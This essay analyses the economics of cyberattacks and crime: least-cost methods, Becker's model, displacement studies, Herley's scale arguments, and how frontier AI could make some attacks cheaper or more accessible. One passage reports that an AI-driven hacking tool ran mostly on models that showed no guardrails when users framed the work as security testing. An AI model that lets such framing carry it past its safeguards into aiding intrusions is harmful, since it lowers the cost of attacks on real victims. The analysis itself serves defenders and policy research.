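# Attacker economics and whether frontier AI changes which attacks are cheapest

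## What an attack costs and what a cheaper attack means

People who attack computers, whether criminals after money or governments after secrets, mostly use the cheapest method they expect to be good enough for their purpose. This is the least-cost sufficient method, where cost includes the attacker's time, skill and risk of prison as well as money. Frontier AI models, the most capable AI systems of the day, can write software, search it for flaws and hold a convincing conversation, so they change some of these costs.

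### One break-in, stage by stage

From July 2021 to November 2022, a Russian named Aleksei Volkov worked as an "initial access broker", breaking into the networks of American companies and selling the access. His customers included Yanluowang, a ransomware group. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files, and the criminals then demand payment for the key. The case is ordinary except that it ended in court, so the sums involved are on record.

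Volkov began by choosing targets, among them a bank and an engineering firm, according to CyberScoop's *Russian national pleads guilty to breaking into networks for Yanluowang ransomware attacks*. To get in, he looked for a vulnerability (a flaw in software) and used an exploit (a working way to take advantage of the flaw). Some vulnerabilities are zero-days, which the software's maker does not yet know about and so cannot fix. Brokers seldom need zero-days, because many companies are slow to install fixes for publicly known flaws. The other common way in is phishing, which means sending a message that tricks its reader into giving up a password or opening a malicious file.

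A single foothold is rarely worth much, so the intruder has to move through the network. The DFIR Report's *Cat’s Got Your Files* (2025) describes this stage of an attack with a different ransomware, Lynx. The intruder logged in with a stolen password, so needed no exploit to get in, and within minutes used a second stolen account, an administrator's, to reach the server that controls logins for the whole network. The intruder then created accounts with names much like real ones, mapped the shared folders, paused, and later copied out sensitive files.

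In the next stage, Yanluowang's members stole their victims' data and encrypted what remained, and some of the companies had to shut down temporarily. The last stage was turning this into money. The group demanded between $300,000 and $15 million at a time, according to ITPro's *Russian sentenced to jail for his part in ransomware attacks*. Executives got threatening phone calls, and the group flooded victims' networks with junk traffic. The demands came to $24 million across seven businesses. Two victims paid about $1.5 million between them, and Volkov's share was a little over $256,000, according to The Record's *Russian hacker to plead guilty to aiding Yanluowang ransomware group* (2025).

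Security specialists usually divide the sequence into more stages. A widely used scheme from the defence company Lockheed Martin has seven, the last of which is "actions on objectives", when the intruder does what he came to do. Golden Gate Institute's *Attack Chain Analyses*, a study of how AI might affect the volume of attacks, adds a separate step for monetisation, turning access into money the attacker can keep. That seems right for crime, since Yanluowang had already done the technical work when it sent its demands, yet it collected about 6% of what it asked for.

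### What the attacker pays

Each stage has its own mix of costs.

| Stage | What the attacker does | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | Looks for organisations with a way in and the means to pay | Time |
| Getting in | Exploits a vulnerability, phishes a password or buys access | Skill or money; possible loss of the exploit |
| Moving around | Gains wider permissions and reaches the important machines | Skill and time; a growing chance that someone notices |
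| Taking something of value | Copies, encrypts or destroys data | Time; near-certain discovery if the attack is ransomware |
| Turning it into money | Negotiates, collects, launders and divides the proceeds | Risk of arrest; partners' shares; time |

Attackers can substitute money for skill, and skill for money. Volkov charged up to $1,000 for access to a network, plus a percentage of any ransom, so a crew that could not break into anything could buy access and pay most of the price only if the victim paid. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Economics of Cyberattacks* (Garg and Dev, 2024) describes the wider division of labour. A ransomware campaign needs a system for sending phishing messages, the malware and its keys, and somebody to answer the victims' questions, and different people may supply each. Besides charging fees, each extra partner adds a way for the campaign to fail, and if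 every part must work, the campaign can be no more reliable than its least reliable partner.

Some skills are expensive however an attacker gets them. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, cites earlier research in which finding a zero-day flaw could take months of expert work. AI systems have since become much better at finding them, but the figure helps explain why zero-days were long used mainly by governments and a few rich gangs.

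The risk of punishment is harder to price. The FBI traced ransom payments to a cryptocurrency account that Volkov had verified with his own passport, and police arrested him in Rome. He was sentenced to 81 months in prison and ordered to repay at least $9.17 million, according to the Department of Justice's *Russian Citizen Sentenced to Prison for Hacking into U.S. Companies*. The repayment is about 35 times his share of the ransoms. But a calculating criminal would multiply the penalty by the chance of receiving it, and that chance was probably small while Volkov stayed in Russia, which does not extradite its citizens.

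An attacker can also lose a method once defenders have seen it. In 2022 the security company Kaspersky found a flaw in Yanluowang's encryption and released a free tool that unlocked victims' files. Victims it worked for no longer had to pay for a key, so the group could only demand money from them by threatening to publish stolen data. Zero-days carry the same risk, since each use gives defenders a chance to notice the flaw and the maker a chance to fix it. An attacker who has one therefore has good reason to save it for targets that cheaper methods can't breach.

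### Fixed and variable costs

Some costs fall on the attacker once, and others come back with every victim. Developing an exploit or setting up servers is a fixed cost, because the same exploit serves for one target or ten thousand. Researching a particular employee and writing to her is a variable cost, because the next employee needs the same work again. If *F* is the fixed cost, *v* the variable cost per target and *n* the number of targets, the total is

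*C(n) = F + vn*

and the cost per target is *F/n + v*. As *n* grows the fixed part shrinks towards nothing, and *v* is nearly all that remains.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one attacker pays $50,000 for an exploit and then $10 per target, while another spends $500 on equipment and $2,000 worth of labour on each victim. The labour-intensive method costs less for up to 24 targets, and the exploit costs less from 25 on. At 10,000 targets, the exploit costs $150,000 and the labour-intensive method about $20 million. The exploit allows a scalable attack, whose total cost grows much more slowly than the number of targets. The labour-intensive method is a targeted attack, which needs fresh effort for each victim. The least-cost sufficient method therefore depends on how many victims the attacker has in mind.

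If AI does nine-tenths of the labour, the targeted method costs $200 per victim instead of $2,000 and remains the cheaper choice up to 260 targets. This changes the cheapest method for every attacker with between 25 and 260 targets, even though nobody has invented a new one. A fall in the price of exploits would have the opposite effect. So the claim that "AI makes attacks cheaper" is too vague to support many predictions unless it specifies which cost has fallen.

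A fall in cost at one stage may also have little effect. Golden Gate Institute asks why criminals who carry out 1,000 attacks of some kind each week don't carry out 2,000. The limit may be a rate-limiting step, a stage that gets harder the more attackers do of it, such as finding more vulnerable companies. Or it may be an outside reaction, such as police taking an interest once the damage is large enough. On this model, AI substantially raises the number of attacks only if it helps with every rate-limiting step, the increase is not close to provoking an outside reaction, and defenders do not gain as much from the same advance. For example, free phishing emails would not have helped Yanluowang much if its main difficulty was getting companies to pay.

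### Four effects AI could have

People who warn about AI and hacking often have different things in mind. Four effects need separate names.

A *new technique* is something nobody could do before. Cryptocurrency exchanges often ask new customers to show their face to a camera. Greig (2026) reports in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* that in November 2026 Amazon described a campaign that fed AI-generated faces into such checks in real time. Forgers have long been able to fake identity papers, but without AI they could not convincingly wear a stranger's face on live video, on demand.

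A *newly profitable* attack is one that was already possible but used to cost more than the attacker could expect to gain. Golden Gate Institute gives the example of knocking a website offline by imitating real visitors and filling in forms to tie up its databases. This is harder to block than a plain flood of traffic, but the attacker has to study each site and write a script for it, which made it too expensive to use against large numbers of small sites. If a small shop would pay $500 to get its website back, an extortionist would lose money on an attack that costs $2,000 but profit from one that costs $200.

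A *newly accessible* attack was possible before, but only for experts. The FBI's alert concerned Artex, a free tool that connects almost any AI language model to hacking software. The bureau said it lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex intrusions against several targets at once. In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, published on Schneier on Security, the security writer Bruce Schneier treats this wider access as the main change. He recalls the "script kiddies" of the 1990s, who used other people's hacking tools without understanding them, and argues that AI widens the same gap between what people can do and what they have learned to do. He also worries that the long training behind a dangerous skill usually instills a professional conscience, while a tool provides the ability without the training or the conscience.

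An attack has become *cheaper* if it was already common and criminals now do it more often or faster. The FBI says some intruders using Artex went from choosing a target to having administrator-level access in under three hours. How much that saves depends on the alternative. The Lynx intruder reached the central server in minutes because somebody had already stolen the right passwords, and AI is of little help to an attacker who can buy such passwords for a small sum.

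One tool can have several of these effects at once, as Artex evidently does. The same attack can also fall under different labels for different people, since a break-in that is cheaper for an expert is newly accessible to a novice. These labels overlap with those of Rodriguez and colleagues, who distinguish "capability uplift" (more people can launch sophisticated attacks), "throughput uplift" (attacks get faster and more numerous) and novel risks from autonomous systems. Their categories correspond roughly to newly accessible attacks, cheaper attacks and new techniques, but they have no separate category for newly profitable attacks.

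The omission could matter for measurement. Their paper proposes to track attackers' costs the way statisticians track inflation, by repeatedly pricing a "basket" of typical attacks as AI improves. It chooses those attacks partly by how often each kind occurs, so an attack that nobody attempts because it is unprofitable would probably enter the basket late, after AI had already made it worthwhile. The basket is meant to evolve, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

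### Two questions and two kinds of defence

Schneier in effect argues that newly accessible attacks are the dominant effect of the four. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) leans towards cheaper attacks, having seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks but no new kinds of weakness behind them, as Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*. The difference matters to defenders because if AI mostly multiplies familiar attacks, familiar defences should still stop them, provided that organisations have those defences and keep them up at the new pace. A truly new technique might bypass them.

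The other question is where protection is to come from: whether basic security measures or model safeguards remove more of the risk.

Basic security measures, also called cyber hygiene, are an organisation's routine defences for its own systems. In June 2026 the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) listed the main ones: exposing fewer systems to the internet, installing security fixes ("patches") faster, dealing with software that its maker no longer supports, controlling who can log in to what, and preparing for incidents. Multi-factor login, which asks for a second proof of identity besides the password, and backups that ransomware cannot reach are also basic measures.

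Model safeguards are the measures an AI developer takes to prevent misuse of its models. They include training models to refuse harmful requests, filtering inputs and outputs, banning accounts, checking customers' identities and releasing the most capable models only to selected users. They work best when the developer runs the model itself, and much less well for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without supervision.

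Patches and model refusals affect different parts of an attacker's costs. A patch closes a hole to all attackers, whether or not they use AI, but only on machines where someone has installed it. A refusal denies a source of cheap labour to every would-be attacker who uses that model, whoever the victim is, but how much this raises their costs depends on the price of the next-best source. On the Artex installations that attackers controlled, the FBI found mostly Chinese models, above all DeepSeek's Flash family, which was capable and fairly cheap and showed no guardrails when the user presented the work as security testing.

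## How offenders choose a method and what they do when it is blocked

When a company installs a patch or an AI model refuses a request, the attacker can give up, pick another victim or try another way in. Criminologists debated this choice long before computer crime existed, because it affects how much crime a lock prevents. If the burglar goes next door, the lock has only moved the burglary to another household.

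### Becker's formula

The economist Gary Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated crime much as economists treat the choice of a job. On his account, a person offends if the expected utility of doing so exceeds what he could get by using his time and resources some other way. Utility means how much somebody values an outcome, and expected utility averages the possible outcomes, giving more weight to the likelier ones. With two outcomes, conviction or escape, the formula is

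*EU = p·U(Y − f) + (1 − p)·U(Y)*

where *p* is the probability of conviction, *Y* the gain from the crime, *f* the punishment expressed in money, and *U* the function that turns money into utility. Becker counts "psychic" gains in *Y* as well as cash, so a thrill can be part of the pay.

For someone who neither likes nor dislikes risk, the formula reduces to *Y − pf*. Aleksei Volkov, the access broker, made about $256,000 and has to repay at least $9.17 million. From those figures alone, his crimes were worth committing if he put the chance of conviction below about 2.8%. If he could have earned $100,000 honestly in the same time, the threshold drops to 1.7%, and counting his prison sentence lowers it further.

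Judges have long thought that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity. Becker inferred from this that offenders as a group are risk-seekers. Doubling the probability of punishment (*p*) while halving the penalty (*f*) leaves the expected loss unchanged but makes the crime less of a gamble, so the change should deter only people who like gambling. A simpler explanation is that many offenders give little thought to a distant and unlikely penalty. On either explanation, raising the chance of being caught should deter more than lengthening the sentence.

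The formula deals with whether to offend, but it extends easily to the choice of method. Becker himself noted that the number of offences of one kind depends on the risks and penalties attached to competing kinds. His formula leaves out the cost of carrying out the crime and the chance that it fails. With those added, the value of method *i* to someone indifferent to risk is

*Vᵢ = sᵢYᵢ − cᵢ − pᵢfᵢ*

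where *s* is the chance of success and *c* the cost in money, time and skill. If several methods lead to the same gain and are all likely enough to succeed, the best is the one with the lowest *c + pf*, which is the least-cost sufficient method. Suppose a defender blocks it. The offender moves to the next-best method if that is still worth more to him than his best lawful alternative, and otherwise stops. So the formula allows for both outcomes, and which one happens depends on how good the next-best method is.

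### Choices that are good enough

Becker said his approach did not assume perfect knowledge or lightning-fast calculation, but he had little to say about how real offenders decide. The criminologists Derek Cornish and Ronald Clarke took up that question in *The Reasoning Criminal* (1986). In their rational choice perspective, offenders try to benefit themselves, but they decide with limited time, information and ability. They take a method that seems good enough instead of surveying every option to find the best, a way of choosing that the economist Herbert Simon called "satisficing". Cornish and Clarke also insisted on studying one type of crime at a time, since a burglar and a fraudster weigh different things.

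Offenders weigh a crime's "choice-structuring properties". *Motorcycle Theft, Helmet Legislation and Displacement* (Mayhew, Clarke and Elliott, 1989) lists the ones that matter for theft: how many targets there are and how easily the offender can reach them, the skill, planning and time required, the likely yield, whether the goods need reselling, the physical danger, any need for violence, and the risk of punishment. One crime can replace another only if it serves the same purpose and involves similar effort and risk. For example, a broker who can no longer profit from insider trading might try some other fraud, but he is unlikely to start mugging people. Similarly, an access broker whose exploit stops working can easily switch to another exploit or to stolen passwords, but he may not have the skills to run a romance scam over the telephone.

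Situational crime prevention, a programme that Clarke led, is based on the idea that if offenders respond to effort, risk and reward, changing the situation can prevent a crime without changing the person. Steering locks add effort, cameras add risk, and marking property cuts the reward by making it harder to sell. Later versions also try to remove provocations and excuses, partly in answer to critics who pointed out that many offenders are angry or drunk.

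The more damaging criticism was that crime has deep causes in poverty, upbringing or personality, so an offender stopped by a lock will find another way to offend. Some criminologists call this the hydraulic view because it treats crime like water under pressure. If it is right, blocking methods does not reduce crime overall.

### Displacement and its opposite

Displacement occurs when offenders respond to a preventive measure by switching to another method, target, place, time or kind of crime. *Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion* (Guerette 2009), a guide for American police, calls displacement "benign" if the new crimes do less harm than the old ones and "malign" if they do more. The opposite effect is diffusion of benefits, in which crime also falls among targets the measure did not protect. This may happen because offenders overestimate how far the measure reaches or decide that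 finding the remaining easy targets is no longer worth the trouble.

The best-known count of displacement and diffusion is by Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers. They started with more than 200 evaluations of situational measures, of which 102 checked for at least one of the two effects, for a total of 574 checks. Displacement appeared in 26% of the checks and diffusion in 27%.

| Type | What the offender changes | Checks | Displacement seen | Diffusion seen |
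|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Offence | Kind of crime | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | Type of victim or object | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Tactical | Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Temporal | Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |

In the 13 studies with enough data to compare sizes, spatial displacement was on average smaller than the gain. This is strong evidence against the hydraulic view, at least for the sorts of crime that police usually record. It is weaker evidence about attackers who change their methods, because nearly half the checks concerned place and only 49 concerned tactics. The two reviewers who coded each study asked only whether its data were "consistent with" displacement, and the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* treats the percentages as a general guide to probability. Evaluators can miss displacement altogether if offenders leave the district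 or switch to a crime that victims seldom report. Guerette gives internet fraud as an example of a switch that is hard to detect.

*The unintended consequences of crime prevention measures*, a newer review from CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, covers studies published up to March 2021 and has higher figures. It found signs of displacement in 38 of the 69 studies that looked for it (55%) and signs of diffusion in 30 of 33 (91%). These figures are hard to compare with the earlier ones, because CREST counts a study if it found any sign of the effect, while Guerette and Bowers count each check separately. Researchers who measure diffusion may also be those who expect to find it. Most of the evidence is again about place. Spatial displacement appeared in 28 studies and a change of tactics in only three, two among burglars and one among pirates. CREST names terrorism among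 the crimes for which this gap in the evidence matters.

*Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* (Telep and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 43 studies of medium-sized and large areas, where short moves by offenders would still be detected, and also found that displacement was uncommon. However, *Then they simply go somewhere else* found some displacement in the German city of Leipzig. After the city banned weapons from one zone, the centre of recorded crime moved towards the zone's edges, most clearly for theft.

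Offenders' motives explain some of the variation. Trevor Bennett and Richard Wright, who interviewed burglars in the 1980s, found that 43% would look for another opportunity after being thwarted, while some took it as a sign of bad luck and went home. Guerette distinguishes "instrumental" offenders, who want money, from "expressive" ones, who act on emotion. People in a rage do not compare methods, which is a fair objection to Becker. But they are also less likely to look for a substitute when the situation changes, so the objection does little to weaken the case for situational prevention. Career criminals and addicts are more likely to persist, and criminals who attack companies for a living are more like them than like opportunists.

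### Helmets, bank cards and metal detectors

From 1976, West Germany phased in a law requiring motorcyclists to wear helmets, with no penalty for riding without one. In August 1980 the police began to issue on-the-spot fines. The purpose was road safety, but a thief who rode off without a helmet now attracted attention. Motorcycle thefts, which the law had not reduced before the fines, fell from about 150,000 in 1980 to about 50,000 in 1986, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 49*. All other theft rose by 21% in the same years, so a general decline in stealing cannot explain the fall.

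Mayhew and colleagues had predicted where displaced thieves would go. Professionals who sold motorcycles would buy a helmet. Joyriders and people who wanted a ride home would not have one with them, and their nearest substitutes were cars and bicycles. Car thefts rose only from about 64,000 to 70,000, much as they had risen in the years before the fines. Even if the fines caused the whole increase, that is six extra car thefts for every hundred motorcycle thefts prevented. Bicycle thefts rose in 1981 and 1982, but by 1986 they were more than 50,000 below the 1980 figure, although changes in insurance may account for part of that fall. Evidently many thieves wanted a motorcycle only if taking one was very easy.

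British steering locks had the opposite result at first. After they became compulsory on new cars, the share of stolen cars that were new fell from 20.9% in 1969 to 5.1% in 1973, but total thefts hardly changed because thieves took older cars without locks, which were very close substitutes. West Germany had required the locks on old cars as well as new ones, and thefts there fell and stayed down. Thefts fell in Britain too as the unprotected cars wore out. Webb (1994), in *Steering Column Locks and Motor Vehicle Theft*, found that the reduction had lasted for decades in Germany, Britain and America.

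Of these cases, bank card fraud is the closest to computer crime. British banks replaced the signature with a chip and a four-digit PIN, mostly during 2004 and 2005. *UK bank fraud up by 11% in 2012*, a post on the Cambridge security researchers' blog Light Blue Touchpaper, puts the cost at £1–2 billion. The chip is much harder to copy than the magnetic stripe, and losses in British shops fell from £218.8 million in 2004 to £73 million in 2007, according to the industry. But criminals can use a stolen card number by telephone or online without the card. *Chip and PIN sends card fraud online in the UK* (Pinsent Masons, 2005) reports that this "card-not-present" fraud rose from £70.2 million in the first half of 2004 to £90.6 million in the first half of 2005. Other criminals copied the magnetic stripe, which British cards still carried, and used the copies in countries without chip readers.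 *UK card fraud on the rise* reports a 126% increase in fraud abroad in one year.

| Losses on UK cards | Total | Card-not-present | Counterfeit cards | Card-not-present share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | £427.0m | £212.7m | £98.6m | 50% |
| 2008 | £609.9m | £328.4m | £169.8m | 54% |
| 2010 | £365.4m | £226.9m | £47.6m | 62% |
| 2016 | £618.1m | £432.3m | £36.9m | 70% |
| 2025 | £594.9m | £423.5m | £4.7m | 71% |

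The figures to 2010 are from PYMNTS's *Card fraud losses at lowest level since 2000*, and the later ones are from UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026). Counterfeiting grew until 2008, then fell sharply as other countries adopted chips. Total losses were higher in 2025 than in 2004, when they were £504 million, so displacement looks complete.

Chip and PIN does not explain all of the rise in online card fraud, because online shopping was growing anyway and would have brought more fraud with it. According to The Global Treasurer's *2008 Fraud Figures Highlight Chip and PIN Impact*, card-not-present losses rose by 243% between 2001 and 2008 while online shopping rose by 524%. If the two figures cover roughly the same trade, losses per pound spent fell by about 45%. Fraud of all kinds fell from 0.14% of card spending in 2004 to 0.12% in 2008, and UK Finance puts it at 0.057% in 2025.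 Some fraud surely moved online, since criminals already had stolen card numbers and could use them there for the same purpose, but nobody can tell from these totals how much of it moved because of the chip.

Criminals then changed their method again in response to online security. Banks now send customers one-time passcodes to confirm purchases, and criminals talk customers into revealing them. Between 2016 and 2025, card-not-present cases rose from 1.4 million to 3.2 million while the average loss per case fell from £300 to £132, so criminals now have to defraud more than twice as many people for about the same sum.

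Hijacking became harder in January 1973, when American airports began to screen all passengers. In *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking* (1978), the economist William Landes counted 11 hijackings of American aircraft from 1973 to 1976. He estimated that there would have been 41 to 67 more without the screening and the higher chance of arrest after 1972. Many earlier hijackers had wanted passage to Cuba or a ransom, and an agreement of February 1973 obliged Cuba to return or punish hijackers, so the metal detectors were not the only reason hijackings fell.

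Walter Enders and Todd Sandler's *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (1993) examined what politically motivated hijackers did instead, a question Landes did not ask. Enders and Sandler took quarterly counts of international terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988 and fitted a model in which each type of attack could influence the later number of every other type. After airports introduced metal detectors, hijackings fell, but assassinations and other kinds of hostage-taking rose. Fortifying American embassies similarly reduced attacks on the buildings but increased assassinations of officials away from them. Enders and Sandler concluded that making one tactic harder or riskier pushes terrorists towards others, while cutting their resources or making all tactics harder or riskier should reduce terrorism overall. Their evidence is a correlation over time across many different groups,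 so it cannot show that the same people who gave up hijacking took up kidnapping.

Some offenders also choose a method by imitation. Robert Holden found in *The Contagiousness of Aircraft Hijacking* (1986) that successful hijackings in the United States led to further attempts of the same type, whereas failed ones did not. The copycats had not compared all the available methods, but copying something that has just worked is an easy way to find a method that is good enough. Holden's result therefore fits Cornish and Clarke better than it fits a strict reading of Becker.

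### Why terrorists keep to guns and bombs

The University of Maryland's Global Terrorism Database lists 181,691 attacks from 1970 to 2017, with 1993 missing. The main weapon was explosives in 51% of them, firearms in 32%, incendiary weapons in 6%, and knives or other hand weapons in 2%. In 8% the weapon is unknown. Chemical weapons account for 321 attacks, biological weapons for 35 and radiological weapons for 14, together about one attack in 490.

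Many of these attacks took place in civil wars, where guns and explosives are already at hand and people know how to use them. Elsewhere, attackers use what they can get. Vehicles were the main weapon in only 136 attacks (car bombs count as explosives), but a man with a lorry killed 86 people in Nice in 2016 without needing specialist skill or a weapons supplier. The British government estimated that the London bombings of July 2005, which killed 52 people besides the bombers, cost less than £8,000. An organisation that can do that much harm for so little money has little reason to try new methods, and the terrorism historian Bruce Hoffman has described terrorists as conservative in their operations despite their radical politics.

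A database built from news reports seldom includes plots that collapse early. If exotic weapons fail more often in preparation, the database understates how many groups have tried them. But this bias also strengthens the point about cost, because most of the missing cases involve people who spent money and time and got nothing.

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement, is the main exception. It had thousands of members, including trained scientists, and spent tens of millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. Investigators identified nobody harmed by its attempts to use biological agents. Its two main nerve gas attacks, in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killed about 20 people and injured thousands. The London bombers killed more than twice as many for a tiny fraction of the money. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig et al., 2011), which drew on interviews with former members,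 describes years of accidents and failures that a less wealthy or less secretive group could hardly have survived.

Least-cost reasoning does not explain why Aum kept going. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, preached an apocalypse and was fascinated by poison gas, so the weapon was part of what he wanted and guns would not have been a full substitute. Followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh had a more practical aim when they poisoned food in Oregon in 1984. They hoped to keep voters at home during a local election, and they made 751 people ill without killing anyone. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, were sent by someone who worked at the US Army's biodefence laboratory and already had the skill and access that Aum had tried to buy.

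### How much of the least-cost claim survives

Becker's formula can account for all these exceptions if it includes "psychic" income. Joyriders enjoy the ride, Asahara wanted gas, and some hackers want other hackers' admiration. But a theory that can explain any choice by adding the right pleasure afterward predicts nothing. The formula makes testable predictions only if researchers state the offender's purpose and costs before looking at the data, as Mayhew and colleagues did with cars and bicycles.

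Offenders who want money, or a political result that several methods could bring about, usually choose a cheap method that they know and that has worked for someone else. An unfamiliar method takes time to learn and carries risks they cannot judge, so a method that is cheap for others may not be cheap for them. When a defender blocks their method, they tend to switch if a close substitute exists, as car thieves did by turning to older cars and card fraudsters did by using stolen card numbers. If no close substitute exists, they often stop, as many motorcycle thieves did. This pattern fits poorly with people who act in anger and with the rare group that prizes a particular weapon. Habit also weakens it, because an offender whose method still works may never learn that a cheaper one exists. The "work-averse" attacker model describes this behavior in computer crime.

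Nearly all this evidence concerns methods that became more expensive, whereas AI makes some methods cheaper, and offenders may not respond to both changes in the same way. A blocked offender has to change something, but one who is still making money can ignore a better tool for years, until a friend shows it to him or somebody sells it ready to use. However, the hijackers Holden studied quickly took up a new method once they had seen it succeed, so publicity may matter as much as price.

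## Why most possible computer attacks do not pay

An attacker on the internet can reach almost anyone, and most of the people he can reach are badly protected, yet few of them come to harm. Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley, computer scientists at Microsoft, posed this puzzle in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011). In a survey they cite, 90% of people reused passwords across accounts, 41% shared passwords with other people, and 14% had never changed their bank password. In September 2010, 58% of Windows users still ran Windows XP, which was nearly nine years old. Professionals could be careless too, since more than 60% of system administrators had not applied the fix that stops the Slapper worm, long after its release. Yet estimates put the share of users who had an account hijacked each year below 5%.

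### Profit on average

The computer security maxim that a system is only as strong as its weakest link holds when one determined attacker faces one defender, because the attacker can keep trying until something works and the defender has to block every way in. But it cannot describe everybody's situation at once. Herley points out in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that two billion internet users would outnumber even two million criminals by a thousand to one. No criminal has time to study a thousand people and find the weakest point of each.

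An attacker who wants money also has to come out ahead on average. Herley writes the condition as

*E{G} − C > 0*

where *E{G}* is the expected gain from an attack, averaged over the failures as well as the successes, and *C* is its cost. *C* has to include finding victims and monetisation as well as breaking in. This is much the same as the formula for the value of a criminal method, *sY − c − pf*, with the chance of success and the yield combined in *E{G}* and the risk of punishment counted as one more cost.

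Herley argues that *C* is above zero even when a script does the work, because if attacks cost nothing, criminals would attack every target continuously and spam would overwhelm all other traffic. Setting up the script and its servers also costs something, and a script that finds dozens of victims on its first day may not find dozens more the next.

Many attacks that work on particular people lose money on average, because the attacker must pay to try them on everyone. For example, some people use their dog's name as a password. Suppose, with invented numbers, that trying the dog's name opens the bank account of 1 person in 10,000 and that each account yields $500. Across a million people, the attack yields $50,000. If finding out each dog's name costs ten cents, the attacker spends $100,000 and loses $50,000. He can't target only the 100 people whose accounts would open, because he can't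 identify them until he has paid to look everybody up.

Florêncio and Herley turn this into a formula for an attack on *N* people. In slightly simplified notation, the attacker's expected profit is

*U = (1 − b) · Σ pᵢGᵢ − C(N)*

where *b* is the chance that the bank or other service provider stops the fraud, *pᵢ* the chance that person *i* falls for the attack, *Gᵢ* what the attacker gains if she does, and *C(N)* the cost of reaching all *N*. The more effort people make, the lower each *pᵢ*. Since the attacker earns the sum, what matters to him is the effort of the whole crowd. If most people take a simple precaution, the attack may stop paying, and then the few who didn't bother escape as well.

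The formula also explains some less obvious failures. Criminals compete, so if ten of them try the most common passwords, they get into the same accounts and have to share whatever is there. A profitable attack can also go unused because another one pays better. Steven Murdoch and colleagues found a way to make a shop's card terminal accept a stolen chip card without the right PIN. Florêncio and Herley saw no need for thieves to use it while European shops still accepted American cards, which did not have the same protection. This is another example of the least-cost sufficient method, and the same gap let criminals use copied British cards abroad.

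### Scalable and targeted attacks

Whether the sum comes out positive depends heavily on how *C(N)* grows. Herley defines a scalable attack as one for which

*C(2N) ≪ 2·C(N)*

so that reaching twice as many people costs much less than twice as much. If the total cost is *F + vN*, one attack on *2N* people saves one payment of *F* compared with two attacks on *N*, and that is a large part of the total only while *vN* is small. Take the attacker who paid $50,000 for an exploit and $10 per target. Going from 100 targets to 200 raises his costs from $51,000 to $52,000, but going from 10,000 to 20,000 raises them from $150,000 to $250,000. Even a small charge per victim eventually spoils the economies of scale, so attacks that stay scalable across millions of people have to be almost completely automatic. Phishing emails and self-spreading viruses qualify. Guessing passwords from someone's favourite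 team doesn't, and neither does any attack that requires the criminal to be near the victim. Herley concludes that only a minority of attack types are scalable, although they are the ones everybody sees.

*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) compares targeted attackers with those who attack at scale, using a real spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and earned about $2,800. Herley assumes the spammer broke even. A targeted attacker who spends an hour on each victim, valued at the minimum wage, reaches 386 people for the same money, or about one for every 900,000 the spammer reaches.

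Personal messages work better than generic ones. In an experiment that Herley cites, 16% of people fell for an ordinary phishing email and 72%, or 4.5 times as many, fell for one tailored to them. But if tailoring improved the spammer's results by the same factor, it would be worth less than three thousandths of a cent per message to him. No human writer could work at that price, so for decades attackers sent impersonal messages in bulk and rarely tailored them.

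To match the spammer's earnings, the targeted attacker needs

*N_t · Y_t · V_t ≥ N_s · Y_s · V_s*

where *N* is the number of people each attacker reaches, *Y* the share who succumb, *V* the average value of a victim, and *t* and *s* stand for targeted and scalable. If she reaches a ten-thousandth as many people and her victims are worth a thousand times as much, she has to succeed ten times as often. Better messages alone will not close a gap of that size, so she needs richer victims. This requires wealth to be concentrated in a few people and visible from outside. Wealth certainly is concentrated, since fewer than 2% of Americans have more than the average, but for the same reason she has no interest in the other 98%.

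An attacker who targets individuals needs to earn as much as a spammer only because she could be sending spam instead. In this example the spammer barely covers his costs, so an average of $7.25 per attempt would be enough for her. Her main difficulty is that most people would yield nothing, so she has to know in advance whom to try.

### Finding viable targets

A viable target is one who would succumb and yield more than the attack costs. Whether somebody is viable depends on things that an outsider can't see, such as how she reacts to a frightening phone call, so the attacker has to rely on signs like her address, age or job. Let *d* be the share of viable targets in the population, and *T* the share of attacks that have to succeed for him to make a profit. If each attempt costs $50 and each success brings in $1,000, for example, *T* is 1 in 20. When *d* is small, Bayes' theorem gives approximately

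*P(viable | signs) ≈ d · P(signs | viable) / P(signs | not viable)*

and the left-hand side has to be at least *T*. Herley takes the case where 1 person in 10,000 is viable and the attacker needs 1 success in 20. The signs then have to be *T/d* = 500 times commoner among viable targets than among everybody else.

Suppose each attack costs $50 and each success earns $1,000, so the attacker must succeed about 1 time in 20 to break even. If a population of a million contains 100 viable targets and half of them show the signs he looks for, then only about 1 in 1,000 of the remaining people can show them too. He would attack about 1,050 people and succeed with 50. Mammograms, which doctors have refined for decades, are much less selective. In a study Herley cites, they flagged 94% of women with cancer and 6.5% of women without it, a ratio of about 14.5. A criminal whose signs were as good as a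 mammogram would attack about 65,000 people to find 94 victims, spending over $3 million to earn $94,000.

An attacker could use stricter signs to choose targets, but he would then miss most of the viable ones. In another of Herley's examples, 1 person in 100,000 is viable and 1 attack in 10 has to succeed for the attacks to pay. With the imperfect signs Herley assumes, the attacker can profitably attack fewer than 1% of the viable targets. A beginner also needs a large collection of victims to learn what victims look like, so he has trouble finding the first ones. Defenders can waste an attacker's time by creating fake accounts that look promising. Herley has applied the same reasoning to Nigerian email scams.

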